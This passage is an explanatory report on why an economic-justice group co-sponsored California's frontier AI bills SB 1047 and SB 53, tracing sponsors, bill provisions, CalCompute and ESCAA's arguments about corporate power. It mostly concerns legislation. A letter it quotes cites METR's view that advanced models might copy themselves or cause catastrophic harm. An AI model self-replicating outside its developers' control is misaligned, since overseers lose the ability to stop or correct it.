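# Why an economic-justice group co-sponsored California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53

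## The two bills, their sponsors and how they came together

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both bills identify these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. They mainly address catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model, for instance through a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

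Three outside organizations co-sponsored each bill. In each case, two worked mainly on severe AI risks and the third was Economic Security California Action (ESCAA), which campaigns for guaranteed income, for tax credits that go to low-income families, and against monopoly power. The part of the bills closest to ESCAA's usual work was CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster where researchers, startups and others without a large company's budget could build AI models.

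### What a sponsor does

In the US Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. In California, the State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* calls that legislator the "author" and defines a "sponsor" as any legislator, private individual or group who "develops a measure and advocates its passage". The author keeps the formal powers, including the power to drop the bill, while the sponsor does much of the work.

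*Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, a guide by two Sacramento lobbying specialists, LeBov and Micheli (2023), shows how much work a sponsor does. It describes the sponsor's lobbyist as more or less an extension of the legislator's own staff. Before a bill is introduced, the sponsor usually researches the problem, drafts language and a fact sheet, sounds out committee staff and the governor's office, and chooses a legislator to ask to introduce it. Afterward, the sponsor negotiates with opponents, looks for witnesses, and lobbies committee members and the administration. If the governor vetoes the bill, the sponsor has to decide whether to try again.

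Outside groups often sponsor bills in California. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022) examined the state's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found an outside sponsor on 40% of the bills that legislators introduced and on more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills were more likely to pass even when Kroeger matched them with otherwise similar bills. Wiener's AI bills were therefore not unusual in having outside sponsors, but their mix of sponsors needs explaining.

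By firm custom, legislators disclose a bill's sponsors, though no statute requires it, and committee staff name them in the analyses they write before hearings. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

### The sponsors

ESCAA is the California affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, a national group that makes grants, runs issue campaigns and pays for research on what it calls economic power. On its California page, *A bold economic agenda for the Golden State*, Economic Security Project traces its work on guaranteed income (regular cash payments to people in need) to Stockton, where it joined Mayor Michael Tubbs in what it describes as the first trial led by an American mayor. It says the effort has since grown to 130 pilots reaching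 40,000 people, including more than 30 pilots and 10,000 people in California. It also says it helped triple two state tax credits in 2019, the California Earned Income Tax Credit and the Young Child Tax Credit.

Its other line of work is opposing corporate concentration. ESCAA helped set up the California Antimonopoly Table, a network of organizations that want the state to act against dominant companies. It also promotes public options, which are services that government offers alongside private ones. Its model for these is CalRx, the state's program for making affordable medicines, and CalCompute takes the same approach. ESCAA worked on the AI bills alongside much more conventional consumer causes. Its director, Teri Olle, was in Sacramento on April 8, 2025, to testify for a bill against price-fixing software on the same day that SB 53 was due in committee, according to Economic Security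 California Action's *Statement from Teri Olle on Proposals to Democratize AI* (2025).

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53. It is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization founded by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. The center is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, then the fund's senior policy counsel, helped shape SB 1047.

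Encode Justice, a youth organization whose founder and president is Sneha Revanur, co-sponsored both bills, using the shorter name Encode for SB 53. Teenagers started the group to give young people a say over AI. When Wiener introduced SB 1047, Revanur described the bill as protection for her generation and later ones.

The Secure AI Project, another policy group concerned with severe AI risks, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a co-sponsor of SB 53, alongside Encode and ESCAA. When Newsom signed the bill, Economic Security California Action credited the campaign to Wiener, itself, Encode and a "Safe AI Project", apparently meaning the Secure AI Project.

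### What the two bills required

The main dates are these:

- **September 13, 2023:** Wiener unveils SB 294, an "intent bill" that outlines AI legislation for the following year.
- **February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047, with three co-sponsors.
- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047 after both houses have passed it. He convenes a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models.
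- **January 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.

SB 1047 changed considerably before it reached the governor. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the March 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, plus others of similar performance. The analysis quotes a statement by Senator Scott Wiener that the largest models trained so far had used only about a tenth of that computing. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, put the cost of training a model at that threshold at more than $100 million.

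Before training such a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". The term covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage, damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person, and comparably severe threats. A developer that could not rule these out had to:

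- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- build in the means to shut it down completely;
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and test the model after training;
- refrain from training or releasing the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Companies would certify their compliance to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and report safety incidents to it within 72 hours. Falsely certifying a safety determination could be perjury. Operators of large computing clusters would have to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The attorney general could sue violators for up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations. The same draft included CalCompute, whistleblower protections, and a price-transparency clause requiring public, uniform prices for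 access to covered models and computing clusters.

By late August 2024, SB 1047 no longer included the perjury provision or the Frontier Model Division as first proposed. The host of a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, summarized what remained. A developer spending at least $100 million on computing power to train a model would have to write and follow a safety plan, take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, publish its safety test results and undergo a yearly audit. If it broke these rules and its model caused critical harm, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, it could face liability for that harm. Calvin, the guest on the episode, called the bill "remarkably modest" and said it would turn commitments the companies had already made voluntarily into legal duties.

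In his veto message, which the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not explicitly call the bill too strict.

SB 53, which became California's frontier AI safety law, began as a much narrower bill than SB 1047. On the legal publication Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener recalled putting the two least controversial pieces of SB 1047 into a new bill while the governor's expert group did its work. These were the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the provision ESCAA favored. The *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), from April of that year, covers only those two subjects. The bill contained nothing else for some months, and rules for developers returned only after the experts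 had reported.

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed, is lighter than SB 1047. Wiener said that SB 1047 "was a liability law" and SB 53 "is a transparency law". SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train frontier models. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the governor's office, lists the main ones. These companies must publish a framework explaining how their approach to frontier AI incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also takes reports from the public. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for noncompliance. The law bars retaliation against employees who disclose significant health and safety risks, and Wiener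 told his Lawfare hosts that this applies even when the danger breaks no law, a case the older whistleblower rules did not cover.

It is debatable whether the law requires only transparency. Wiener agreed with his hosts that a company with no safety policy could disclose that it had none and accept the embarrassment. But according to the California Legislature's floor analysis (2025), large developers must write protocols, implement them and comply with them. By that account, large developers decide much of what their safety policies contain but must follow what they write, which goes beyond disclosure.

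SB 53 kept CalCompute, but only as a plan. According to the bill's official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, a consortium would design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, but only if the Legislature funds the work.

### Two accounts of how the sponsors met

Every account begins with San Francisco's social life. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that startup founders and people at AI companies had asked him to talk about AI safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons where they described the promise of their work and their worries about it. They were uneasy about relying on nonbinding pledges. The accounts differ on what happened next, particularly on how an economic-justice group became involved.

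Calvin gave one version of events to 80,000 Hours in August 2024, while the bill was still before the Legislature. He said Wiener became interested, published the intent bill, and then looked for organizations that could help turn it into full legislation. Wiener contacted the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, ESCAA and Encode Justice, and the three worked on the technical detail. LeBov and Micheli's guide describes the reverse, in which a group with a problem looks for an author.

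The other version comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill. He published it after the veto, drawing on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. In his account, ESCAA's parent was a "generic progressive nonprofit" from outside the AI safety world, which wanted the benefits of AI shared broadly and "came up with the idea of CalCompute". Then "apparently someone made some kind of deal", and the wish lists of the nonprofit and the safety advocates went into a single bill.

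In Alexander's account, SB 1047 was a trade between two camps that each contributed half of the bill, while in Calvin's, both halves were in Wiener's outline before the sponsors arrived. Calvin helped draft the bill, but he was speaking in support of it in the middle of a campaign. Alexander did not help draft it. He was passing on what others had told him, and he hedged the key sentence with "apparently".

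In September 2023, five months before SB 1047 came out, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced an intent bill, an outline that legislators publish to draw comment before they write the full text. The announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described safety testing and disclosure for the most advanced models, liability for foreseeable harms, and identity checks on large customers of cloud companies. It also described CalCompute, under that name, as a computing cluster within California's public university system for AI researchers and smaller developers.

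TIME reported that the bill, less than three pages long, called for a state research cloud for groups outside big industry, such as academia and startups. A San Francisco Chronicle article, republished by Government Technology as *California Bill Could Create Agency to Regulate AI*, quoted a line from the bill on how CalCompute could help give California a central role in evaluating and developing AI systems.

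The safety rules and the public cloud were already in the same framework in September 2023. Wiener's office traced the cloud to Stanford rather than ESCAA, writing that CalCompute "builds on Stanford's National Research Cloud proposal". The only organization the office named as having been consulted was the Alignment Research Center, a research group whose founder, Paul Christiano, praised the framework. The announcement doesn't mention any of the three later sponsors, though the announcement of SB 1047 in February 2024 lists all three as sponsors and quotes each of them. This is the order of events one would expect from Calvin's account, and it is hard to reconcile with a deal that first combined two separate wish lists in SB 1047.

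Alexander's version, in which ESCAA came up with the idea for CalCompute, could still be true. Wiener told Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that he had spent nearly a year meeting people before he introduced SB 1047, so the first conversations took place around the spring of 2023. Someone from ESCAA could have urged him to create a public cloud that summer without any press release mentioning it. The notes to a podcast interview with Olle, *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, credit her with having "had a hand in" CalCompute, which fits either account. But only Alexander's unnamed sources support his version, and a public statement from Wiener's office points to Stanford.

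Calvin's account is also compatible with a weaker kind of bargain. Three organizations agreed to co-sponsor one bill, and each accepted parts of it that it might not have written. Calvin did not explain why Wiener approached ESCAA in particular. The outline included a public cloud, so a plausible guess is that it needed an advocate for public options and the safety groups were not the obvious choice for that role.

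ESCAA clearly adopted the public cloud as its own cause. Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), which announced the bill, presents CalCompute before safety testing. Differences between the 2023 outline and the 2024 bill suggest where ESCAA may have influenced the text. By February 2024 Wiener's office was listing community groups, alongside startups and researchers, among CalCompute's intended users. SB 1047 also included the price-transparency clause, which is missing from the office's description of SB 294 and from the TIME and Chronicle reports. A rule against price discrimination by cloud companies and AI developers is a familiar antimonopoly measure, much closer to ESCAA's program than to either safety organization's. The record doesn't show who proposed it, so it is only an inference that ESCAA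 did, though a better supported one than that ESCAA invented CalCompute.

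## The economic-justice case for rules on catastrophic risk

CalCompute fits the program of a group that campaigns for public options. Rules to keep an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon fit it less obviously. ESCAA defended both with one argument about corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, and Natalie Foster, president and co-founder of the national Economic Security Project, made the argument piecemeal, in press statements, a letter to legislators and an opinion article. Put together, it runs like this:

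1. A few companies control the most capable AI models and the compute needed to build them, meaning the chips and data centers.
2. Companies with that much power put profit ahead of safety and will not regulate themselves, as social media showed.
3. When companies will not restrain themselves, the public needs duties it can enforce against them.
4. When a few companies own something that everyone else in a market needs, the public needs an alternative of its own.
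5. California should therefore place enforceable duties on AI developers and also build a public computing cluster.

### Concentration and self-regulation

ESCAA gave its fullest evidence of concentration in a 2024 letter on SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in its analysis. The group wrote that AI is among the most concentrated markets in America, even though weekly news of deals and new ventures makes the industry look lively. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI business needs. The same companies own other businesses elsewhere in the supply chain, so they can offer better prices or deals to some competitors than to others. ESCAA used this argument to defend the bill's price-transparency clause.

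The committee's staff added figures from the Washington Post on how far universities had fallen behind. Meta was aiming to acquire 350,000 of the specialized chips that AI requires, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022 the technology industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academics produced three. These figures support Foster's point, in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, that the cost of compute keeps smaller entrants out. However, they show a gap in resources, which is not quite the same as a monopoly, and Meta isn't one of the three cloud companies in ESCAA's letter.

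Olle made the claim about profit and safety in June 2024, while technology companies and their investors were campaigning against SB 1047. In a statement from Economic Security Project Action (2024), she said the growth of the internet and social media had shown that "we cannot count on this industry to self-regulate". She said the companies had proved "time and again" that they would not put the public interest above profit. She named no company or episode, apparently expecting her audience to know the history.

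Olle's analogy is about timing as well as motive. She complained that the companies were using "monopoly power and massive budgets" to sway policymakers in Sacramento. If legislators wait until an industry is rich and established, as they did with social media, they face a stronger opponent when they act. Wiener drew the same lesson, telling the committee that the past decade had shown the consequences of letting new technology grow unchecked. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* reported that technology experts were urging California to learn from its delays over social media and tobacco.

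Some AI companies had started to regulate themselves, which complicates the claim that they will not. The committee's staff pointed out in 2024 that the companies SB 1047 would regulate had already committed to similar safeguards. They quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling the US Senate that it was vital for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including testing before release. Olle answered in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that voluntary commitments leave the public "at the mercy of Big Tech".

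A year later, her organization made a milder argument. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) described the bill's safety provisions as putting into law what leading companies had already promised, on the principle of "trust, but verify". This argument is enough to support the safety rules, and it is easier to defend than the flat claim that companies won't regulate themselves. A company may behave well for years and then drop a precaution once it becomes expensive or lets a rival get ahead, but a legal duty would still bind it.

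### Whether either half could stand alone

The safety rules are based on the claim that companies put profit ahead of safety, and CalCompute on the claim that a few companies control compute. Either claim could be true without the other. An industry of fifty AI developers would still need safety rules if each had a reason to neglect safety, and three cloud companies could overcharge a startup even if all three were careful about safety.

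People on several sides treated SB 1047's safety rules and CalCompute as separable. Foster's article, published in January 2025 after the veto, urged legislators not to abandon CalCompute. She described the public cloud as "hidden in the bill" and argued for it without relying on the safety rules. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed SB 1047 but praised it for including CalCompute. The Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice each wrote to the committee about testing, security and dangerous capabilities. The passages the committee quoted from their letters do not mention market concentration.

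The two halves of ESCAA's argument support each other somewhat. Concentration makes the safety problem worse if it gives companies the money to block regulation, which was Olle's complaint in June 2024. It also leaves dissatisfied customers with fewer alternatives. A public cluster could help with safety, since SB 1047 directed CalCompute to support research into the safe and secure use of large AI models. These links are a reason to support both halves together, but someone who accepted only one half of the argument could consistently support only that half of the bill.

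### The theory of public options

A public option changes a market by adding a seller. If a few private companies charge far more for a service than it costs to provide, the state could cap their prices, break them up, or offer the service itself at close to cost. With a public option, people who could not afford the private version gain access, and the private companies must improve their terms or lose customers. The state doesn't have to work out the right price for every private seller, and nobody has to use the public service.

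Foster wrote in her article that public options give people the means to take part in new markets and "balance out structural power imbalances created by monopolies". She gave the US Postal Service and public investment in broadband as examples, crediting both with wider access, innovation and economic growth. She imagined a publicly funded and managed supercomputing network, open to entrepreneurs as well as researchers and government agencies. It would complement private providers and, having no profit motive, would face no pressure to put commercial interests ahead of its users.

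CalRx, California's generic-drug label, puts this theory into practice. Governor Newsom proposed it in 2020, after making drug prices the subject of his first executive order, and the Legislature enacted it the same year. According to CalRx (2023), the proposal targeted "highly concentrated, low competition drug markets", and the law lets the state develop, produce and distribute generic drugs and sell them cheaply. The state started with insulin because the market had failed to provide a low-cost version. Almost the same reasoning applies to compute. In both markets, a few sellers dominate, buyers cannot do without the product, and the state enters as a cheaper seller.

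CalRx took years to put insulin on sale. According to its *Biosimilar Insulin Initiative*, Californians could buy a pack of five insulin pens for $55 from January 1, 2026. The state relies on Civica Rx and Biocon Biologics for this first product, which it sells under its own label while it works with Civica on another version. KFF Health News' *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin* found that the pens were then slow to reach pharmacies. Patient advocates said many people with diabetes did not know about them, and a pharmacist at a Sacramento supermarket was surprised they existed. A low public price puts little pressure on private sellers if buyers don't know about the product or can't find it.

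Foster's precedents for public compute were Empire AI, a $400 million project between New York and a consortium of universities, and the UK's AI Research Resource. Both are good evidence that governments can give academics more computing power. They are weaker evidence that public compute would loosen the technology giants' hold on the market, as she also hopes, because university researchers who get free computing time were probably never going to be large customers of Amazon. It is also unclear whether a state could build a cluster large enough to affect the market, and doing so would be expensive.

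### How the emphasis moved

Economic Security California Action (ESCAA) first presented SB 1047 as a bill about access. The headline of its February 2024 announcement was about a public cloud, and neither of the two passages it quoted from Olle mentioned safety testing. Olle said that AI people developed to serve the public would be a "safeguard" against the methods corporations use to amass power and profit. The announcement covered the duties on developers in a few sentences, alongside the rule on fair and transparent pricing.

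Three months later, the group put safety first. When the State Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, Olle's statement for Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed preventive safety measures for the whole sector, then turned to CalCompute as something "beyond regulating the largest models". Her June 28 reply to the bill's corporate critics didn't mention CalCompute and dealt only with accountability.

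By late August, after the bill had passed the Assembly, she said the industry had "run roughshod over safety" for decades. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), she urged Newsom to sign so that a handful of chief executives and investors could not decide what was safe for millions of Americans. The statement still included CalCompute, now as one way for the public to share in that decision. After the veto a month later, the organization reduced its discussion of access to the technology to a phrase and described SB 1047 as protection against "the risk of extreme harm", the closest it came that year to the language of the safety organizations.

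The most likely explanation is that ESCAA was answering its opponents. They attacked the duties on developers, and at least one liked the public cloud, so a co-sponsor defending the bill in the summer of 2024 had to talk about safety. The change doesn't necessarily mean that ESCAA had come to care more about catastrophic risk or less about compute. Foster returned to the subject of CalCompute in January 2025, after the fight was over, which suggests that the group's priorities had stayed much the same, though campaign statements are poor evidence of a group's private priorities.

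During 2025, Olle's emphasis changed with the contents of SB 53. In April, when the bill contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, she talked about those. By September the bill again included rules for developers, and she gave both parts equal weight, saying the public should expect AI's benefits to be widely shared and its risks to be managed responsibly. On signing day, Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) paired Olle's call to hold developers accountable with the claim that a public option would "dilute this concentrated market".

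### AB 325 and what ESCAA meant by inequality

ESCAA co-sponsored another bill about technology and corporate power in 2025. AB 325, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, bans software that lets companies fix prices with one another. For instance, when landlords all use the same program to set rents, it can steer them toward higher rents without their speaking to one another, and tenants who shop around find the same increase everywhere. Becky Chao of the Economic Security Project later cited research finding that landlords who used one such program, RealPage, charged 4% more, or about $70 a month on average.

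On April 8, 2025, Economic Security California Action (2025) issued one statement for both SB 53 and AB 325. Olle said large companies should not have a "stranglehold on AI" or be allowed to rig prices with secret algorithms. She presented the bills as two steps toward an economy "that works for everyone". Newsom signed both that year.

AB 325 and CalCompute both address markets in which buyers lack a real choice, either because there are few sellers or because many sellers use one program. The safety rules in SB 53 differ because they are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened, whereas AB 325 deals with an ordinary harm that researchers can already measure in dollars of rent. In Economic Security California's (2026) statement on the state budget, Olle looked back on the year and listed AB 325 as a law against algorithmic price fixing and SB 53 as a law "to democratize access to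 AI infrastructure". She didn't mention safety, which isn't surprising because her subject was household costs, but her description shows that she counted CalCompute as the economic policy in SB 53.

The inequality that ESCAA raises in its case for the AI bills is unequal access to AI's tools and gains. The tools are mainly compute. In February 2024, Olle spoke of people with brilliant ideas for science or medicine who lacked the computing power to pursue them. The gains are AI's profits and useful products. In September 2025, Olle said she wanted these to benefit "all of us, not just a handful of corporations and their investors". CalCompute was meant to help with both by letting more people build AI and by directing some of it toward public problems such as medical research, climate change and disaster response.

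CalCompute is a fairly indirect way to reduce inequality. ESCAA's tax credits give money to low-income families, while a computing cluster goes to researchers, entrepreneurs and institutions with the skill to use it, many of whom are not poor. A family in Stockton would benefit only later and indirectly, if someone used the cluster to develop a better treatment or if new competition lowered prices. The immediate inequality that CalCompute addresses is between large technology companies and everyone else who wants to build AI.

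### Jobs, wages and guaranteed income

Although ESCAA is known for guaranteed income, it did not base its case for SB 1047 and SB 53 on AI's threat to jobs in its statements on the bills. Olle and Foster both said AI would transform the economy, but they didn't argue that the bills would protect workers from losing jobs or pay, or connect the bills to cash payments. The bills contained no such protections or payments.

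The national organization, Economic Security Project, gathered 35 experts in April 2024 to discuss AI and economic power. On June 4, two weeks after the Senate passed SB 1047, it published the results as *Building a New Political Economy for AI* (2024). The paper treats AI as a source of political and economic power. It lists possible policies under the headings "regulate", "enforce" and "build", including stronger labor and privacy law, antitrust enforcement and rules to separate businesses that have conflicts of interest. CalCompute, the public cloud, appears under "build". SB 1047 does not appear, and the list of regulations includes transparency about AI models but no duty to test them for catastrophic capabilities. The list came out of a workshop, so it isn't an official ESCAA position on the bill, but it suggests that the public cloud was already on the organization's agenda and that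 the catastrophe rules came from its partners.

The paper also raises the question of how to support workers who "defect, whistleblow, or organize" against harmful uses of AI. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 serve both safety organizations, which want employees to report dangerous models, and labor advocates, who want employers not to punish workers for speaking up. Of all the safety provisions in the two bills, these protections are the closest to a conventional economic-justice program.

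Arguments from jobs and income came in 2026. In April, Chao (2026), in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, cited early evidence that AI was hurting some workers. One study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others. Another found that after ChatGPT's release average wages fell by 4.5% at companies that could substitute AI for labor, relative to companies that could not. Chao's proposals include:

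- an income floor for displaced workers, paid in cash;
- better unemployment insurance, since only 26% of unemployed people in 2022 had applied for it;
- health coverage that doesn't depend on having a job;
- taxes that stop favoring machines over labor, and perhaps an "AI dividend" on the model of Alaska's payments to residents from its oil fund;
- limits on the use of algorithms to set wages and monitor workers;
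- rules requiring cloud and chip companies to treat customers equally.

The cash payments connect ESCAA's best-known cause to AI, but Chao warned that nobody should use them as an excuse for replacing workers or as a substitute for giving workers a say. She mentioned SB 53 only as the law that established CalCompute, which she listed under public investment. Her four main goals concern the social safety net, workers, competition and the cost of living, not catastrophic risk.

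Some of these ideas have support inside the industry. POLITICO's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just published its own policy framework, including a public wealth fund, and that Altman had funded experiments with basic income. Olle said ESCAA had not seen the company contribute to the kinds of policies it was suggesting. ESCAA's argument about power set it apart from the companies it wanted to regulate, whereas an argument for guaranteed income alone would have done little to distinguish it from them.

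Economic Security Project's next priorities were also economic. In *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026), it promised attention in the following months to cash for workers in transition, stronger antitrust law and tax reform. In Sacramento, ESCAA and the startup investor Y Combinator co-sponsored SB 1074, a Wiener bill to stop the largest online platforms from favoring their own products. In Courthouse News' *California senator seeks law to fight Big Tech’s market domination* (2026), Olle compared those platforms to a toll road that starts its own trucking company: "They get the green lights while you get the red lights." ESCAA had made the same complaint in 2024 about cloud companies that compete with their own customers.

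SB 1074 failed in a Senate committee in April (Economic Security California Action [ESCAA], *Big Tech Influence Prevails Over Innovators, Advocates on Self-Preferencing*, 2026). AB 1776, a broader ESCAA-backed update of the state's 1907 antitrust law, passed the Senate on August 30, according to ESCAA's *California Senate Votes to End a Century of Monopoly Impunity* (2026). Olle argued for both bills on the grounds of competition, prices and wages.

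### From corporate power to catastrophe

The weak point in ESCAA's argument is the step from saying that AI companies are too powerful to saying that their models may cause a catastrophe. A company can be very powerful without selling anything that could kill thousands of people. A dominant supermarket chain can overcharge its customers and underpay its suppliers, but that is no reason to require it to have a plan to prevent mass casualties. To justify rules on catastrophic risk, ESCAA needs the further premise that a sufficiently capable AI model could do enormous damage if its developer were careless.

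Olle rarely argued for that premise. In September 2025 she warned that a market controlled by a few giants endangers both innovation and public safety. She presented this as a lesson of history but gave no example and did not explain how market control endangers the public. Three months later President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In Economic Security California Action's *Trump’s Executive Order Hands AI’s Future to Big Tech Billionaires* (2025), she accused companies of endangering children with chatbots and using AI to raise rents and grocery prices. These are serious complaints, but they don't concern the disasters that SB 53's safety rules address.

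ESCAA's argument depends on the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the safety organizations supplied the evidence for it. In its 2024 letter to the Judiciary Committee, the Center for AI Safety cited its 2023 statement on extinction. It also quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which said it was no longer obvious that models more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. ESCAA later signed a milder version of the premise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a joint letter in which the bill's three co-sponsors and others asked for protection for employees who report "material risks of serious catastrophic harm". ESCAA therefore accepted the premise publicly, but its own argument gives someone who doubts the premise no new reason to believe it.

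Even granting the premise, market power may not be the main problem. A developer that releases a model early keeps the profit, but if the model contributes to a disaster, most of the loss falls on other people, and the developer can lose no more than it owns. That gives it a reason to take too little care. A small company has the same reason as a giant, perhaps a stronger one because it has less to lose, so the problem doesn't require a monopoly. *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, also framed the dispute around profit, with companies that want more powerful and profitable models on one side and civil society groups whose values "routinely clash with profit maximization" on the other.

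In its 2024 letter, ESCAA called AI one of America's most concentrated markets, but the joint letter it signed in 2025 said AI companies operate in "hypercompetitive markets", where employees may fear dismissal for raising concerns. Chao has since drawn a distinction under which these claims could both be true: consumers can choose among many AI models and applications, while a handful of gatekeepers supply the chips and cloud services underneath. But if developers skip precautions because they're racing one another, concentration isn't the cause. Cheaper compute would help startups but might not improve safety, and could even add competitors to the race.

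The phrase "Big Tech" obscures part of the difficulty because it covers three groups of companies that only partly overlap. ESCAA's three dominant cloud companies are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The committee's examples of frontier models in 2024 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Economic Security California Action's *New Bill Would Ban Self-Preferencing by Trillion Dollar Big Tech Companies* (2026) named Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple as the platforms SB 1074 targets. Only Google is in all three groups. Investment and supply deals tie many of these companies together, so the label has some basis, but we can learn little about whether Anthropic tests its models properly from evidence that Amazon dominates cloud computing.

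Olle made a better argument in August 2024 and again after Trump's order. She asked, "Who gets to decide the role of AI in our lives?" and answered that the public should, through its elected representatives. This argument needs only a credible chance of very serious harm, which the heads of leading AI companies had acknowledged by signing the statement on extinction. It doesn't require showing that monopolies are unusually careless or that a catastrophe is likely. If a few executives are choosing how much risk everyone else must bear, the public has a claim to take part in that choice, even when the executives are careful. Concentration matters directly because fewer people decide when there are fewer companies at the frontier. SB 53 only partly meets this demand, since large developers still write most of their own safety rules.

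## Why safety organizations wanted the alliance, and the objections to it

ESCAA relied on the safety organizations for the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe. Those organizations wanted a law to address that risk, and they wanted support from people who did not already focus on AI.

### Turning promises into law

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave the fullest version of their case in two podcast interviews in August 2024. On 80,000 Hours, he began with the promises AI companies had made to the White House, and later in Seoul, to test their models for serious risks and take cybersecurity seriously. He doubted that companies would keep these promises while competing with each other. He called safety a "collective action problem" because every company might prefer an industry that tests carefully, but a company that does so alone loses time to its rivals. Left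 to themselves, he said, companies would choose to release products quickly and make money. A law changes that choice by requiring rivals to do the same work.

OpenAI's record shows what he meant. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, published in Current Affairs, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work out how to align AI smarter than people with human values, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. About a year later, OpenAI had disbanded the team and both its leaders had left. Lovely cited a report that the team never received the computing power. The promise was voluntary, so nobody outside the company could enforce it.

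President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report test results to the federal government. SB 1047 dealt with the same dangers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued for a statute on the grounds that a later president could cancel an executive order (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). President Trump canceled Biden's order in January 2025.

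The safety organizations also kept their demands small. Calvin said many people in AI safety wanted a licensing system, government testing of models, or strict liability, under which developers pay for harm however careful they have been. SB 1047 contained none of these. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of what it costs to train a model. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, he argued that people who like AI had reason to want a modest law early, because if a disaster came first, he expected a law like the Patriot Act, written by a few national security officials with little public debate about its downsides.

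Calvin was also thinking about later bills. Luisa Rodriguez, the 80,000 Hours host, asked whether the campaign might be using up limited political capital on a bill that would soon look out of date. He replied that political support was "more like a muscle that you build". The service workers' union SEIU and other groups the sponsors had not counted on had backed the bill, and he said these allies would still be there next time. That explains why a safety organization would want broad support, though he was talking about endorsers, not ESCAA.

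ESCAA's own provisions seem to have interested the safety side much less. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and said he would sign SB 1047 if he were governor, called price transparency and CalCompute "a little bit of a grab bag of other stuff". In July 2025, when Wiener added rules for developers to SB 53, Encode AI (2025) published statements from all three sponsors. Sneha Revanur and Calvin, who had moved to Encode, talked about safety and transparency, as did Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project. Only Teri Olle of ESCAA mentioned CalCompute. The safety organizations probably valued ESCAA as an ally more than they valued CalCompute, although the sponsors may simply have divided up the subjects for a joint press release.

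### The effective-altruism charge

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider human extinction from AI one of the world's most important problems, and its donors have funded much of the work on it. By 2024 the name was a political liability because a jury had convicted the movement's most famous donor, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

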